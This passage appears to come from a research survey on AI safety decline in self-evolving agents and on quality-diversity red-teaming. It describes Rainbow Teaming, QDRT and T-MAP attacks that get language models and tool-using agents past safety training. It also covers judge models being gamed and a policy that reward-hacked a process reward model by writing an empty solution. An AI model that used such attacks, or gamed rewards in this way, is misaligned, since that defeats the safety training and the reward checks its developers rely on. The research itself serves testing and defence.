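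The results for tools are harder to interpret as decline because there is no earlier rate to compare them with. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average.

### Harmless memories, less caution

An agent with a memory also has a longer prompt, and long prompts can themselves change a model's behaviour. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, separated the two effects. Their agents stored experience from harmless tasks only. In a comparison test, they removed those memories and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful web-browsing requests that succeeded:

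| Model | Before | With memories | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |

The content of the memories affects safety. They record how to get things done, but almost never when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe. Adding refusals of harmful tasks to the memory made the agents safer, but they also started refusing harmless requests.

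Some of the increase comes from agents becoming more capable rather than less cautious. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that, in their household tests, 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, had previously failed mainly because of formatting errors. With the memories, the agent got the format right and completed the harmful task. An agent that becomes more capable will look less safe on this kind of test even if it is no more willing to do harm than before.

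### How SEABench attributes a failure to self-evolution

Agents behave differently from run to run, so an unsafe action after an update might have happened without the update. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of agents to try to rule this out. The benchmark simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. It has 48 sequences of ten tasks, and every task can be completed safely. During the first five tasks, one agent may update its instructions, memory or tools after feedback, while its partner may not. The updates then stop, and both agents do five tasks that test safety.

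A failure counts as a result of self-evolution if it meets three conditions:

- the evolved agent acts unsafely;
- its partner does the same task safely;
- a judge model gives a score of at least 4 out of 5 for how strongly the failure traces back to a saved update.

One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Reusing the tool in a later task could leak those details.

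Across three language models, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their partners failed none. The evolved agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. Updating tools was riskiest, with failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory.

The gap between 316 and 0 doesn't measure how often self-evolution causes harm, however. An automatic search rewrote each task up to five times, looking for versions that the evolved agent failed and its partner passed. That makes SEABench a way of finding such failures, much like red teaming. A fairer comparison includes every version of the tasks that the search tried:

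| | Partner unsafe | Partner safe |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved agent unsafe | 591 | 514 |
| Evolved agent safe | 242 | 2,088 |

Here the evolved agents were unsafe in 32% of attempts and their partners in 24%, a statistically significant but far smaller difference. In 242 cases only the partner failed, which is also a reason not to read too much into any single pair. Some updates may have made the agent safer, but many of these cases are probably just variation between runs. If chance produces as many cases in which only the evolved agent fails, it could account for nearly half of the 514 observed.

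The judge model is meant to filter out such coincidences, but it is itself a language model, Kimi K2.5, which is also one of the three models tested. Das and colleagues point out that blaming a particular update would require a stricter comparison between two agents that differ only in that update.

### Unsafe programs that an archive kept alive

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an archive in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They combined OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, with the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. Language models used this set-up to make small programs use fewer resources. Each program had to check whether a user had permission before acting.

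A program can save money by storing the result of a permission check and checking again only when the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw permission without changing the token. The cheaper programs kept acting without permission, while the original program, which checked every time, remained correct.

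The archive still ranked programs by their old scores. In 22 of 48 runs, it kept choosing an unsafe program even after 100 rounds, although every one of those archives also held a correct one. Updating the scores solved most of the problem. The table shows the number of runs, out of 48, that ended with each kind of program after 60 rounds. The last two columns use new combinations of events that played no part in the search:

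| Scores | Unsafe | Fully correct | Unsafe, new tests | Fully correct, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Updated | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

Which programs the system retested also mattered. In a related experiment, retesting only the parents still left an unsafe program in use in the same 22 of 72 runs. Testing programs before using them reduced this to 0 on the original tests.

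Old versions can also help with repairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and had language models edit either the failed version or the original correct one. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. An archive can therefore preserve both a fault and the version needed to repair it. But the programs were small, the editor was fixed, and the researchers introduced the new rule themselves. The experiment shows how an unsafe version can survive in an archive, but it doesn't measure how often self-rewriting agents become unsafe.

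### Accumulation or selection?

Most of the measured decline comes from systems without an archive of competing versions:

| Test | What changes | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | The model's parameters | The latest model |
| Shao and colleagues, memory and tools | Notes or tools | One growing collection |
| Shao and colleagues, AFlow | The workflow | A tree of earlier workflows |
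| Zhao and colleagues | Memory | One growing collection |
| Das and colleagues | Instructions, memory or tools | A single line of versions |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | A small program | An archive |

Selection may make self-rewriting agents less safe, because a search that rewards only performance does nothing to preserve other properties. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a possible cause of decline, since one success shows that an update is useful but not that it is safe to reuse elsewhere. Even without selection, changes can do damage as they accumulate. If each change independently has a 5% chance of breaking a safety check, the check has about a 40% chance of being broken after ten changes.

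Comparing an evolved agent with an unevolved one can't show whether selection or the accumulation of changes made the evolved agent unsafe. Separating the two requires a third agent that goes through just as many changes, but with the search choosing among them at random. If this agent became unsafe just as quickly, selection would not be the problem.

Researchers could run an easier first test on the Darwin Gödel Machine's family tree, which preserves weak agents as well as strong ones. They could give every version the same harmful requests and compare each version with its parent. If safety falls by about the same amount along successful and unsuccessful branches, the changes themselves are probably the cause. If it falls mainly along the branches that the search favoured, that would be much better evidence that selection is the cause than any of these studies provides.

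## Using quality-diversity search to find failures

SEABench looked for failures by rewriting one task at a time, but a quality-diversity search can look for many kinds of failure at once. Its candidates are test situations, and the system being tested stays fixed. A test's fitness is how badly the system fails in it, and its descriptor is the kind of failure or the kind of situation. Each elite is the test that caused the worst failure found so far for its cell. The rest of the loop can stay the same.

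### A robot that guesses what you want

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested a simulated robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The arm uses the joystick movements to predict which bottle on a table the person wants, and helps by moving towards that bottle.

Each test combines an environment with human actions: the positions of the bottles, and five sideways errors in the simulated person's path, each up to 5 cm. Fitness is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds. One descriptor is the distance between the bottles. Another is the size of the person's errors:

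v = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)

If the person is off by 3 cm at one point, 4 cm at another and nowhere else, v is 5 cm. One comparison replaces v with a third descriptor, which estimates how rationally the person steers.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how much error the arm can tolerate and how close together the bottles can be. An archive helps answer these questions because it holds the worst test found for each combination of error and bottle spacing. An optimiser that looks only for the worst case might find a person who always pushes the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find but unlikely to happen.

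They compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, the standard optimiser described earlier. The table gives coverage and QD-score after 10,000 tests, averaged over five runs:

| Search | Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | Distance and error, 2 bottles | Distance and error, 3 bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22.3%; 3,464 | 48.4%; 7,782 | 41.9%; 7,586 |
| CMA-ES | 24.8%; 4,540 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 34.5%; 7,265 |
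| MAP-Elites | 62.8%; 10,128 | 63.0%; 11,216 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

Random sampling does badly because it rarely tests a person who steers well, since five random errors are almost never all close to zero. CMA-ES finds severe failures but concentrates on a few regions.

Many of the failures were expected, such as the arm choosing the wrong bottle when the person steered erratically. But the arm also failed when the person steered almost perfectly, if one bottle stood directly behind the other and the person wanted the one at the back. The arm stopped at the front bottle and stayed there.

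The failure came from the arm's cost function, which made the arm rate a nearby bottle as much more likely to be the goal. As the arm passed the front bottle, this rating rose and the arm moved towards that bottle, cancelling out the person's gentle push. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed this part of the cost function, the arm reached the right bottle. A real user could also free the arm by pushing hard, but would have to work against its movement. The researchers reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a real joystick.

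No descriptor measured whether the bottles were lined up. This failure stayed in the archive because it was the slowest test in a cell for near-perfect steering. A plain optimiser would rank it no higher than any other test that runs out of time. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest making the bottles' alignment a descriptor in the next search, so researchers can use one archive to help choose the descriptors for another.

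Samvelyan describes a similar search against TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. Its fitness measure is regret, which is how much worse TiZero does than a reference policy in the same situation. A hopeless position doesn't count as a failure, because the reference policy would do badly there too.

### Failures that a robot can learn from

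In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used failure search both to test and to improve models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their method, Q-DEG, changes 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours. If a change means the instruction no longer fits the scene, a correction step moves the objects back just far enough for it to fit again.

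The descriptor is the model's internal activity at the start of each run, compressed to two numbers. The search therefore looks for scenes that the model represents differently, without anyone listing the kinds of failure in advance. The compression keeps only about half of the variation in the activity.

The model attempts each scene four times. A scene's fitness is the share of attempts that fail, so three failures score 0.75. If all four fail, the fitness is 0, because the scene may be impossible and provides no successful run to learn from.

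With 3,200 runs per search, CMA-ES found about as many usable scenes as Q-DEG for two of the three models, but the CMA-ES scenes were less varied. For π0.5, the most robust model, Q-DEG found more scenes, and they were also more varied.

Zhao and colleagues then trained each model further on its own successful runs in these scenes. The table gives the average success rate in per cent over the standard tasks and over new scenes from all three searches:

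| Model | Before | After random sampling | After CMA-ES | After Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 79.2 |
| π0.5 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

Q-DEG did best on all three, though its lead over CMA-ES on π0.5 was small. The extra training also made every model slightly worse at the standard tasks. For π0-FAST, success fell from 96.8% to 89.6% with Q-DEG, and further with the other methods. On a real arm, the model trained with Q-DEG moved to the correct bowl more consistently, while the others often went to the same wrong spot.

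### Rainbow Teaming

For a language model, a test is a prompt and a failure is a harmful answer. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an optimiser following a single harmfulness score can keep returning to one family of attacks. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use quality-diversity search for this problem. Their archive is a grid of 10 risk categories, such as fraud or cybercrime, and 10 attack styles, which are ways of trying to get past the model's safety training. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

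Each round has five steps:

1. The search picks a random prompt from the archive and a cell for the new prompt, favouring cells where the attacks are still weak.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt, once for the new risk category and once for the new style.
3. The search discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's.
4. The target, the model being tested, answers the new prompt.
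5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt with the more harmful answer stays.

Unlike basic MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming can target a particular cell, because its descriptors are labels that the mutator can follow as instructions. The drawback is that no separate check confirms that the new prompt belongs in that cell.

The judge compares answers instead of scoring them, for two reasons. A score with a maximum can't guide the search any further once a prompt reaches it, and a search can find prompts that raise the score without being better. Samvelyan and colleagues saw both problems when they used the score of Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard rated the resulting prompts as more effective, but GPT-4 rated them as less effective, and the archive almost stopped changing.

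After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the prompts in the archive as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% as successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. To check the automatic ratings, four of the researchers rated 100 answers from a mixture of archives. They rated 70% of the answers as harmful, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. GPT-4's ratings matched a person's about as often as two people's ratings matched each other (81% and 83%).

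The results also depended on the instructions given to the target. Llama 2's original instructions, which stressed safety, cut the success rate from 92% to 51%. Meta had dropped them because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

### What the archive adds

Samvelyan and colleagues tested the value of stepping stones by removing them in two ways. One version ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, which amounts to repeated sampling. The other modified earlier prompts but never moved them to a different cell. The full method had a higher success rate than both. The second comparison suggests that an attack found for one kind of harm can help find attacks for others.

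They repeated the first comparison on a harmless problem, finding trivia questions that a small model gets wrong and a larger one gets right. Reusing earlier questions filled 97% of the cells with an average fitness of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 for writing every question from scratch. Neither comparison shows whether a grid is better than a simple list of the best candidates, and AlphaEvolve's test doesn't either.

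The similarity filter in step 3 rejects about 24% of new prompts. Removing it raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but also raised a measure of shared wording between prompts from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had filled many cells with near-copies of a few very effective prompts. A full archive can therefore be misleading, since this one held much less information about the model despite its higher success rate.

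Automatic grading was less reliable in cybersecurity. The search looked for prompts that made a model help with cyberattacks and sorted them into an archive by 10 attack tactics and 10 prompt lengths. The automatic graders counted every prompt as successful against all four models tested. Human experts, who graded only one run per model, confirmed 94% and 92% for the two smaller models and 80% for each of the two larger ones. The search had used the same grading method to select its prompts, so it could have favored prompts that the graders wrongly counted as successful.

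### Repairing the model and searching again

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the failures to repair Llama 2-chat 7B. They built 15 archives containing 1,500 prompts in total and set aside three archives for testing. A larger model wrote a safe refusal for each of the other 1,200 prompts, and they trained Llama 2-chat 7B further on these examples.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the three unused archives, rated by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
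| Attacks from PAIR, a different search method | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search against the model | 92% | 39% |
| School maths problems solved | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge questions answered | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The repair reduced the model's general ability only slightly. The prompts in the unused archives were new, but the search had developed them against the old model. A fresh search, which adapts to the repaired model, still found working attacks for 39 of every 100 cells. The 0.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how well the model would resist someone who keeps trying. Samvelyan and colleagues expect more rounds of search and repair to lower the 39%.

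Meta used Rainbow Teaming on Llama 3. According to Samvelyan, who developed the method with colleagues there, it also helped improve the safety of the model, which the company built into Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger. Others have used it to generate training data. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes running it repeatedly, with 120 cells per archive, to collect 800 prompts for training a reasoning model to be safer.

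### Training specialised attackers

Rainbow Teaming produces a fixed set of prompts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, instead train language models that can keep writing new ones. Their method, QDRT, uses 14 risk categories and 11 styles, giving 154 cells. It trains four small attacker models by reinforcement learning and divides the styles among them. Every 400 training steps, it checks which styles each attacker produces most and reassigns the styles accordingly.

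An attacker receives a risk category c and a style s and writes a prompt. Its reward is:

reward = P(c) · P(s) · harmfulness

P(c) and P(s) are the probabilities that judge models give to the requested category and style, and the third factor is the probability that the target's answer is unsafe. If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is their product, 0.36. A very harmful answer of the wrong kind gets a reward near zero. QDRT also keeps an archive with several prompts per cell, and the attackers learn from both these prompts and their new attempts.

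The table gives QD-score and coverage on three open models from 2024. The highest possible QD-score is 154. Ruby Teaming extends Rainbow Teaming by storing earlier successes, and GFlowNets is the strongest previous method for training a single attacker.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1; 40% | 53.2; 66% | 60.0; 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5; 58% | 74.8; 82% | 64.6; 54% |
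| GFlowNets | 80.2; 74% | 77.0; 75% | 101.3; 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2; 96% | 93.9; 98% | 130.2; 98% |

On average, QDRT's QD-score was 26% higher than GFlowNets' and its coverage was 28% higher. The two gains are similar because nearly all of the improvement in QD-score came from filling more cells. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average harmfulness per filled cell was about 0.7 for both methods.

The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less even, because Rainbow and Ruby Teaming started from a raw set of known attacks, while the trained attackers started from a version that another attack method had already improved. Judge models also produced both the training rewards and the final scores. Wang and colleagues reclassified the styles with an independent model, and QDRT kept its lead, but they did not recheck the harmfulness scores. Those scores came from a version of Llama Guard, and a search had gamed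 a model from the same family in the Rainbow Teaming experiments.

### Agents that act on their instructions

Unlike a chatbot, an agent with access to email or files can take harmful actions as well as write harmful text. *T-MAP* (2026) presents a MAP-Elites search for such failures across 8 kinds of risk and 8 attack styles. A judge model sorts each attempt into one of four levels: the agent refuses, gets an error from its tools, carries out part of the harm, or carries out all of it.

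T-MAP learns from the agent's actions as well as its text. One language model compares a successful attempt with a failed one and explains the difference. Another keeps a record of which sequences of tool calls tend to work. T-MAP uses both the explanation and the record to guide the next prompt.

The researchers tested agents based on GPT-5-mini in five environments, including Gmail, Slack and a web browser, all in sandboxes. Each search could try 300 prompts per environment. The table gives the average results for the final 64 prompts:

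| Method | Refused | Harm fully carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell, no search | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Repeated fresh prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% |
| Refining prompts within each cell | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Evolution in the style of Rainbow Teaming | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% |

With the same number of prompts, evolution across cells did about three times as well as repeated sampling and twice as well as refinement within cells. Most work on language models as variation operators offers weaker evidence than this for moving attacks between cells. T-MAP's own lead is harder to judge because T-MAP makes extra language model calls for each prompt.

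A search could fill many cells by rewording a request that always leads to the same actions. The T-MAP paper therefore counts the different sequences of tool calls that caused harm. T-MAP found an average of 21.8 per environment, compared with 12.8 for Rainbow-style evolution.

The method also worked on larger models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused relatively often, while Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were easier to attack. The attacks might succeed less often in real use, where a system may check permissions or ask the user to confirm an action.

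Other recent work changes what the search evolves or how it keeps the results diverse. *OpenART* (2026) tests agents by evolving the environments they work in. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* groups prompts into species by how similar their text is, instead of using a grid. This avoids a fixed list of categories, though prompts with different wording may still exploit the same weakness.

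### Who benefits from an archive of failures?

An archive of working attacks is useful to attackers as well as developers. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that Rainbow Teaming is poorly suited to misuse, because it needs a lot of computing power and its undirected search is unlikely to produce a prompt for a particular purpose. They also withheld the instructions they gave the mutator.

Their own results weaken the point about undirected search. In a separate test, they aimed the method at 100 specific harmful requests and generated 1,000 prompts, which succeeded on 41 of the requests, as classified by Llama Guard. PAIR, which is designed for specific requests, succeeded on 11 with 2,000 prompts from the same mutator. With a stricter classifier, the method still did better, succeeding on 7 requests to PAIR's 1.

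The argument about how much computing power these searches need is also weaker now. The Rainbow Teaming project had access to 128 to 256 high-end graphics processors, and a run took about two days. A QDRT experiment takes about as long on two processors. The code for both QDRT and T-MAP is public, and the T-MAP paper includes examples of successful attacks with sensitive details removed.

Someone who obtains a finished archive doesn't need to run a search. When Samvelyan and colleagues tried each archive on other models, its success rate was on average half its rate on the original target. Prompts developed against Llama 3-Instruct 8B worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time.

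Still, breadth helps a developer more than an attacker. An attacker may need only one working prompt, which methods that use less compute can find, while a developer needs to know about as many weaknesses as possible. The repair experiment shows that training on them can make the known attacks almost useless. The case for publishing the search method is therefore stronger than the case for publishing the archive. A developer can repair its own model before releasing the prompts, but it can't repair other companies' models or the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

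## What a well-filled archive of failures shows about safety

After Llama 2 was trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks, a new search still found working attacks for 39% of the cells. Suppose its developers kept searching and repairing until only 5% of the cells held a working attack. The worst remaining failure could still be severe, as Shihab and Afrin (2026) prove in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They also work out what can be concluded from such a result.

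A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning. Developers use the scores to choose among solutions and to train language models. Shihab and Afrin look for edits that make a correct maths solution wrong but raise its score. They measure the severity of each failure by how much the score rises, on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model trained to earn high scores could learn to write incorrect solutions like these.

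### Three kinds of coverage

For an archive of failures, "coverage" can mean three things:

- **Visited cells:** the search has run at least one valid test there.
- **Failure cells:** the search has found a failure there above a chosen severity.
- **Repaired cells:** after the repair, someone has established an upper limit on the severity of every failure still possible there.

In an example grid of 25 cells, a search visits every cell and finds failures in 10. The developer trains the model on those failures, and a second search finds none. Visited coverage is 100%, and failure coverage was 40% before the repair. Strictly speaking, repaired coverage is still 0%, because the second search may have missed failures. In practice, evaluators count a cell as repaired if a fresh search finds nothing serious there. This is useful evidence, but the results below assume a proven limit.

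### What the share of repaired cells implies

If a share ρ of the cells is repaired, then:

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ)

Here ε is the highest severity left in the repaired cells, and U is the highest severity in the other cells before the repair. The term ζ is the largest increase in severity that the repair causes in those other cells. It is included because training against one failure can make another worse.

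Suppose 95% of the cells are repaired to 0.02, the rest are at most 0.9, and the repair has no side effects. The average is then at most 0.95 · 0.02 + 0.05 · 0.9 = 0.064, and at most 5% of the cells exceed 0.02, but the worst case can still be as high as 0.9. If the repair made the other cells worse by up to 0.05, the average could reach 0.0665 and the worst case 0.95.

The average also counts every cell equally, but real requests may not be spread evenly across cells. If half of all requests fall in the unrepaired cells, the limit on the average rises to 0.46. An attacker who knows the worst cell can target it with every request.

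Unless every cell is repaired, no formula based only on the share of repaired cells can guarantee that the worst case has improved. Suppose every cell starts with a severity of 0.9 and a repair lowers all but one to 0. The worst case is still 0.9, whether the archive has 100 cells (99% repaired) or a million (99.9999% repaired).

Shihab and Afrin illustrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and a simulated repair lowered every cell it had found to 0.017. The last column shows what the worst severity would be if it fell in proportion to the share of cells left over:

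| Cells covered | Worst remaining severity | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the search reached about 155 more cells but not the worst one. At 99.8%, one cell remained, and it was about nine times as severe as the repaired ones. The simulated repair only overwrote numbers, so this experiment checks the arithmetic but does not test whether training can repair a real model.

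### How a worst-case limit returns

A limit on the worst case requires knowing how far any possible attack is from a tested one, and how quickly severity can change over that distance:

worst severity ≤ ε + L · r

Now ε is the highest severity among the tested attacks after the repair. The covering radius r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance.

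Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each attack, and the evaluator has tested attacks at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every attack is within 0.1 of a tested one. If L is 2 and ε is 0.02, the worst severity is at most 0.02 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.22. Without the test at 0.9, an attack at 1 would be 0.3 from the nearest test, and the limit would rise to 0.62, even if the evaluator added a thousand tests between 0 and 0.5.

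For language models, both r and L are hard to obtain. The distance has to reflect the whole attack, including the maths problem and the exact wording, and nobody can list all possible wordings. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that a standard component of language models has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Limits exist for restricted inputs, but they grow with the length and size of the input, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

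Sudden changes are the main problem. If replacing one word moves an attack by only 0.01 but raises its severity from 0 to 0.9, L is at least 90. Even a covering radius of 0.01 then gives a limit of 0.92, which is too high to be useful. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) derives a similar limit for programs that predict how an environment behaves. That limit holds where behaviour changes smoothly but not where the environment abruptly resets, and the danger the paper measures lies entirely in these resets.

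### An audit of a real model

Shihab and Afrin then tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open process reward model, on correct solutions to 107 school maths problems. Their grid combined five kinds of edit with five edit sizes. The edits included adding a confident conclusion, inserting sentences that appear to check the answer but don't, and slightly changing the final number. They allowed 45 tests per problem and used a program to compare every final answer with the known one.

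When a solution's score was the average of its step scores, the search found 44 failures in 10 of the 25 cells. The largest gain was 0.294. When a solution's score was its lowest step score, the search found only one failure.

Most of the failures came from padding. Suppose the steps of a correct solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an average of 0.8. Changing the answer lowers the last step's score to 0.3 and the average to 0.67. Adding six harmless-looking steps that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.86, above the correct solution's 0.8. The padding does not change the lowest score, which stays at 0.3. In a separate test, padding with no deceptive content worked as well, so the false checks did not have to be persuasive.

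The number of failure cells was a poor guide to how serious the failures were. In a second process reward model, from RLHFlow, the search found failures in all 25 cells, but the largest gain was 0.005. In a third, every measured change was exactly zero because the test software had failed to read the model's scores. Shihab and Afrin excluded that result, which could have been mistaken for perfect robustness.

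They also put the first model's figures into the worst-case formula. They set the distance between different kinds of edit to at least 1, and used the steepest change they had observed, 0.46, as L. Assuming repair brought the tested cells down to 0.02, the limit was 0.02 + 0.46 · 1 = 0.48, whether they counted 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells as tested. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25, because every smaller set left out a whole kind of edit. Neither limit is a guarantee, since the true L may be higher and the 25 cells do not cover every problem and wording.

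### What the repair achieved

For the main repair experiment, Shihab and Afrin searched for failures on 53 problems, trained the model on what they found, and ran new searches on the other 54. They compared the archive with other sources of attacks and with training on ordinary solutions only. Ranges show the results of repeated training runs:

| Training examples | Problems with a failure, out of 54 | Average gain per problem |
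|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.021 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2–4 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Random attacks | 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Attacks from every cell in turn | 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Strongest attacks only | 2 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary solutions only | 8 | 0.021 |

The archive was no better than the other sources of attacks, although it supplied 20 examples and they supplied 13. Shihab and Afrin therefore attribute the improvement to adversarial training, meaning training on attacks, rather than to the archive's diversity. But all 20 examples were padding attacks, so there was little diversity to test. The grid was also so small that MAP-Elites wasn't needed to explore it. With the same budget, trying every cell in turn found failures in 48% of cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites.

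The average improved more than the worst case, as expected from the theory. With the archive, the average gain fell by between 57% and 72%, while the largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. An earlier comparison seemed to show a much larger improvement, from 44 failures to one, but it did not use matched searches before and after.

### Failures the archive can't show

Shihab and Afrin's grid contains only edits that someone thought of. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to earn high scores from the same Qwen model. They scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, the rule that had blocked almost all the padding. The language model learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. It received the maximum score of 1.0 and got 0% of the answers right. An empty solution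 contains no wrong step, and it would not have fit in any cell of the grid. Tiwari and colleagues had earlier searched for strings of text that would inflate the Qwen model's scores and failed to find any, which had given false reassurance about what a different kind of search would find.

An archive also misses failures that its definition of failure excludes. In *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), the edits keep the solution correct, but adding steps still inflated the Qwen model's scores. An archive that accepts only wrong solutions would discard those cases.

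Attacks can also vary within a cell, so training may teach the model to resist the stored attack but not a differently worded one in the same cell. Shihab and Afrin tried new wordings, but these rarely worked even on the original model, so their test provides little evidence about the repair. The same attack can also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reduces the influence of lucky results by using a quarter of all test runs to retest solutions already in the archive. It removes each of these solutions, tests it again, and returns it only if it qualifies on all its results so far.

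Judge models add errors of their own. The maths audit avoided most of them because the right answers were known, but harmful text has no answer key. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with human ratings of answers to attacks, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. These cases were harder than usual because people had rated only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Still, the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so adding judges is not a dependable remedy.

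False alarms build up in an archive, just as lucky runs do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and 100 tests land in a cell, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. With 100 tests in each cell of a 25-cell grid, about 16 cells would show failures even if the model never fails. Missed failures make cells look repaired. If measured severities could be too low by up to ν, the worst-case limit rises by ν.

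### What an evaluator should report

A report on such a search needs enough detail for readers to tell a safer model from a weaker test:

- All three kinds of coverage, with the definition of the cells and the number of tests in each.
- The worst severity found after the repair, and the failure rate at several thresholds. In the Qwen audit, 16.8% of problems had some failure, but only 3.7% had one with a gain above 0.1.
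- Results from a fresh search after the repair, on new problems and with at least one kind of attack left out of the training.
- Margins of error based on whole problems, because many of the attacks are variants of one another.
- The judge's error rates on a sample that people have checked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging the same answers and found that the choice could change which model looked more robust.

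Researchers who find no failures should also state how much that result proves. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no failures in 520 independent tests puts the failure rate below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. That would still allow up to 5,700 failures in a million similar requests, and it doesn't limit how bad a failure can be.

Each attack in a quality-diversity search builds on earlier ones, so the tests are not independent. By Kaur's reasoning, the whole search counts as one trial, however many prompts it tries. Its value depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. If it finds failures in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a clean result is nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. That ratio drops to 1.5 if the search finds failures in 85% of safe models. Evaluators can estimate the rate for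 unsafe models by running the same search on models known to have the fault, but Kaur notes that developers almost never report it.

An additional random sample can help estimate what remains undiscovered. *STADS* (2018), a work on software testing, borrows a method that ecologists use for undiscovered species. The method estimates the chance that the next random test will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 kinds appear exactly once in 1,000 random tests, that chance is about 1.2%.

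Even a huge random sample is too small for very rare harms. Kaur compares the odds that a model fails at a given rate with the odds that it fails at half that rate, and calculates that 100,000 tests without a failure can't halve the ratio between them if the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The evaluator should then say that testing cannot settle the matter and name the other evidence for the safety claim.

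## Whether open-ended search can be kept safe

A repaired language model stays the same while people test it, but an open-ended search keeps producing new agents, programs or problems. Tests of its current results may therefore be poor evidence about later ones. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a tension between creativity and control. The freedom a search needs to find unexpected results also allows it to produce unwanted ones.

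### What the designer wants and what the agents pursue

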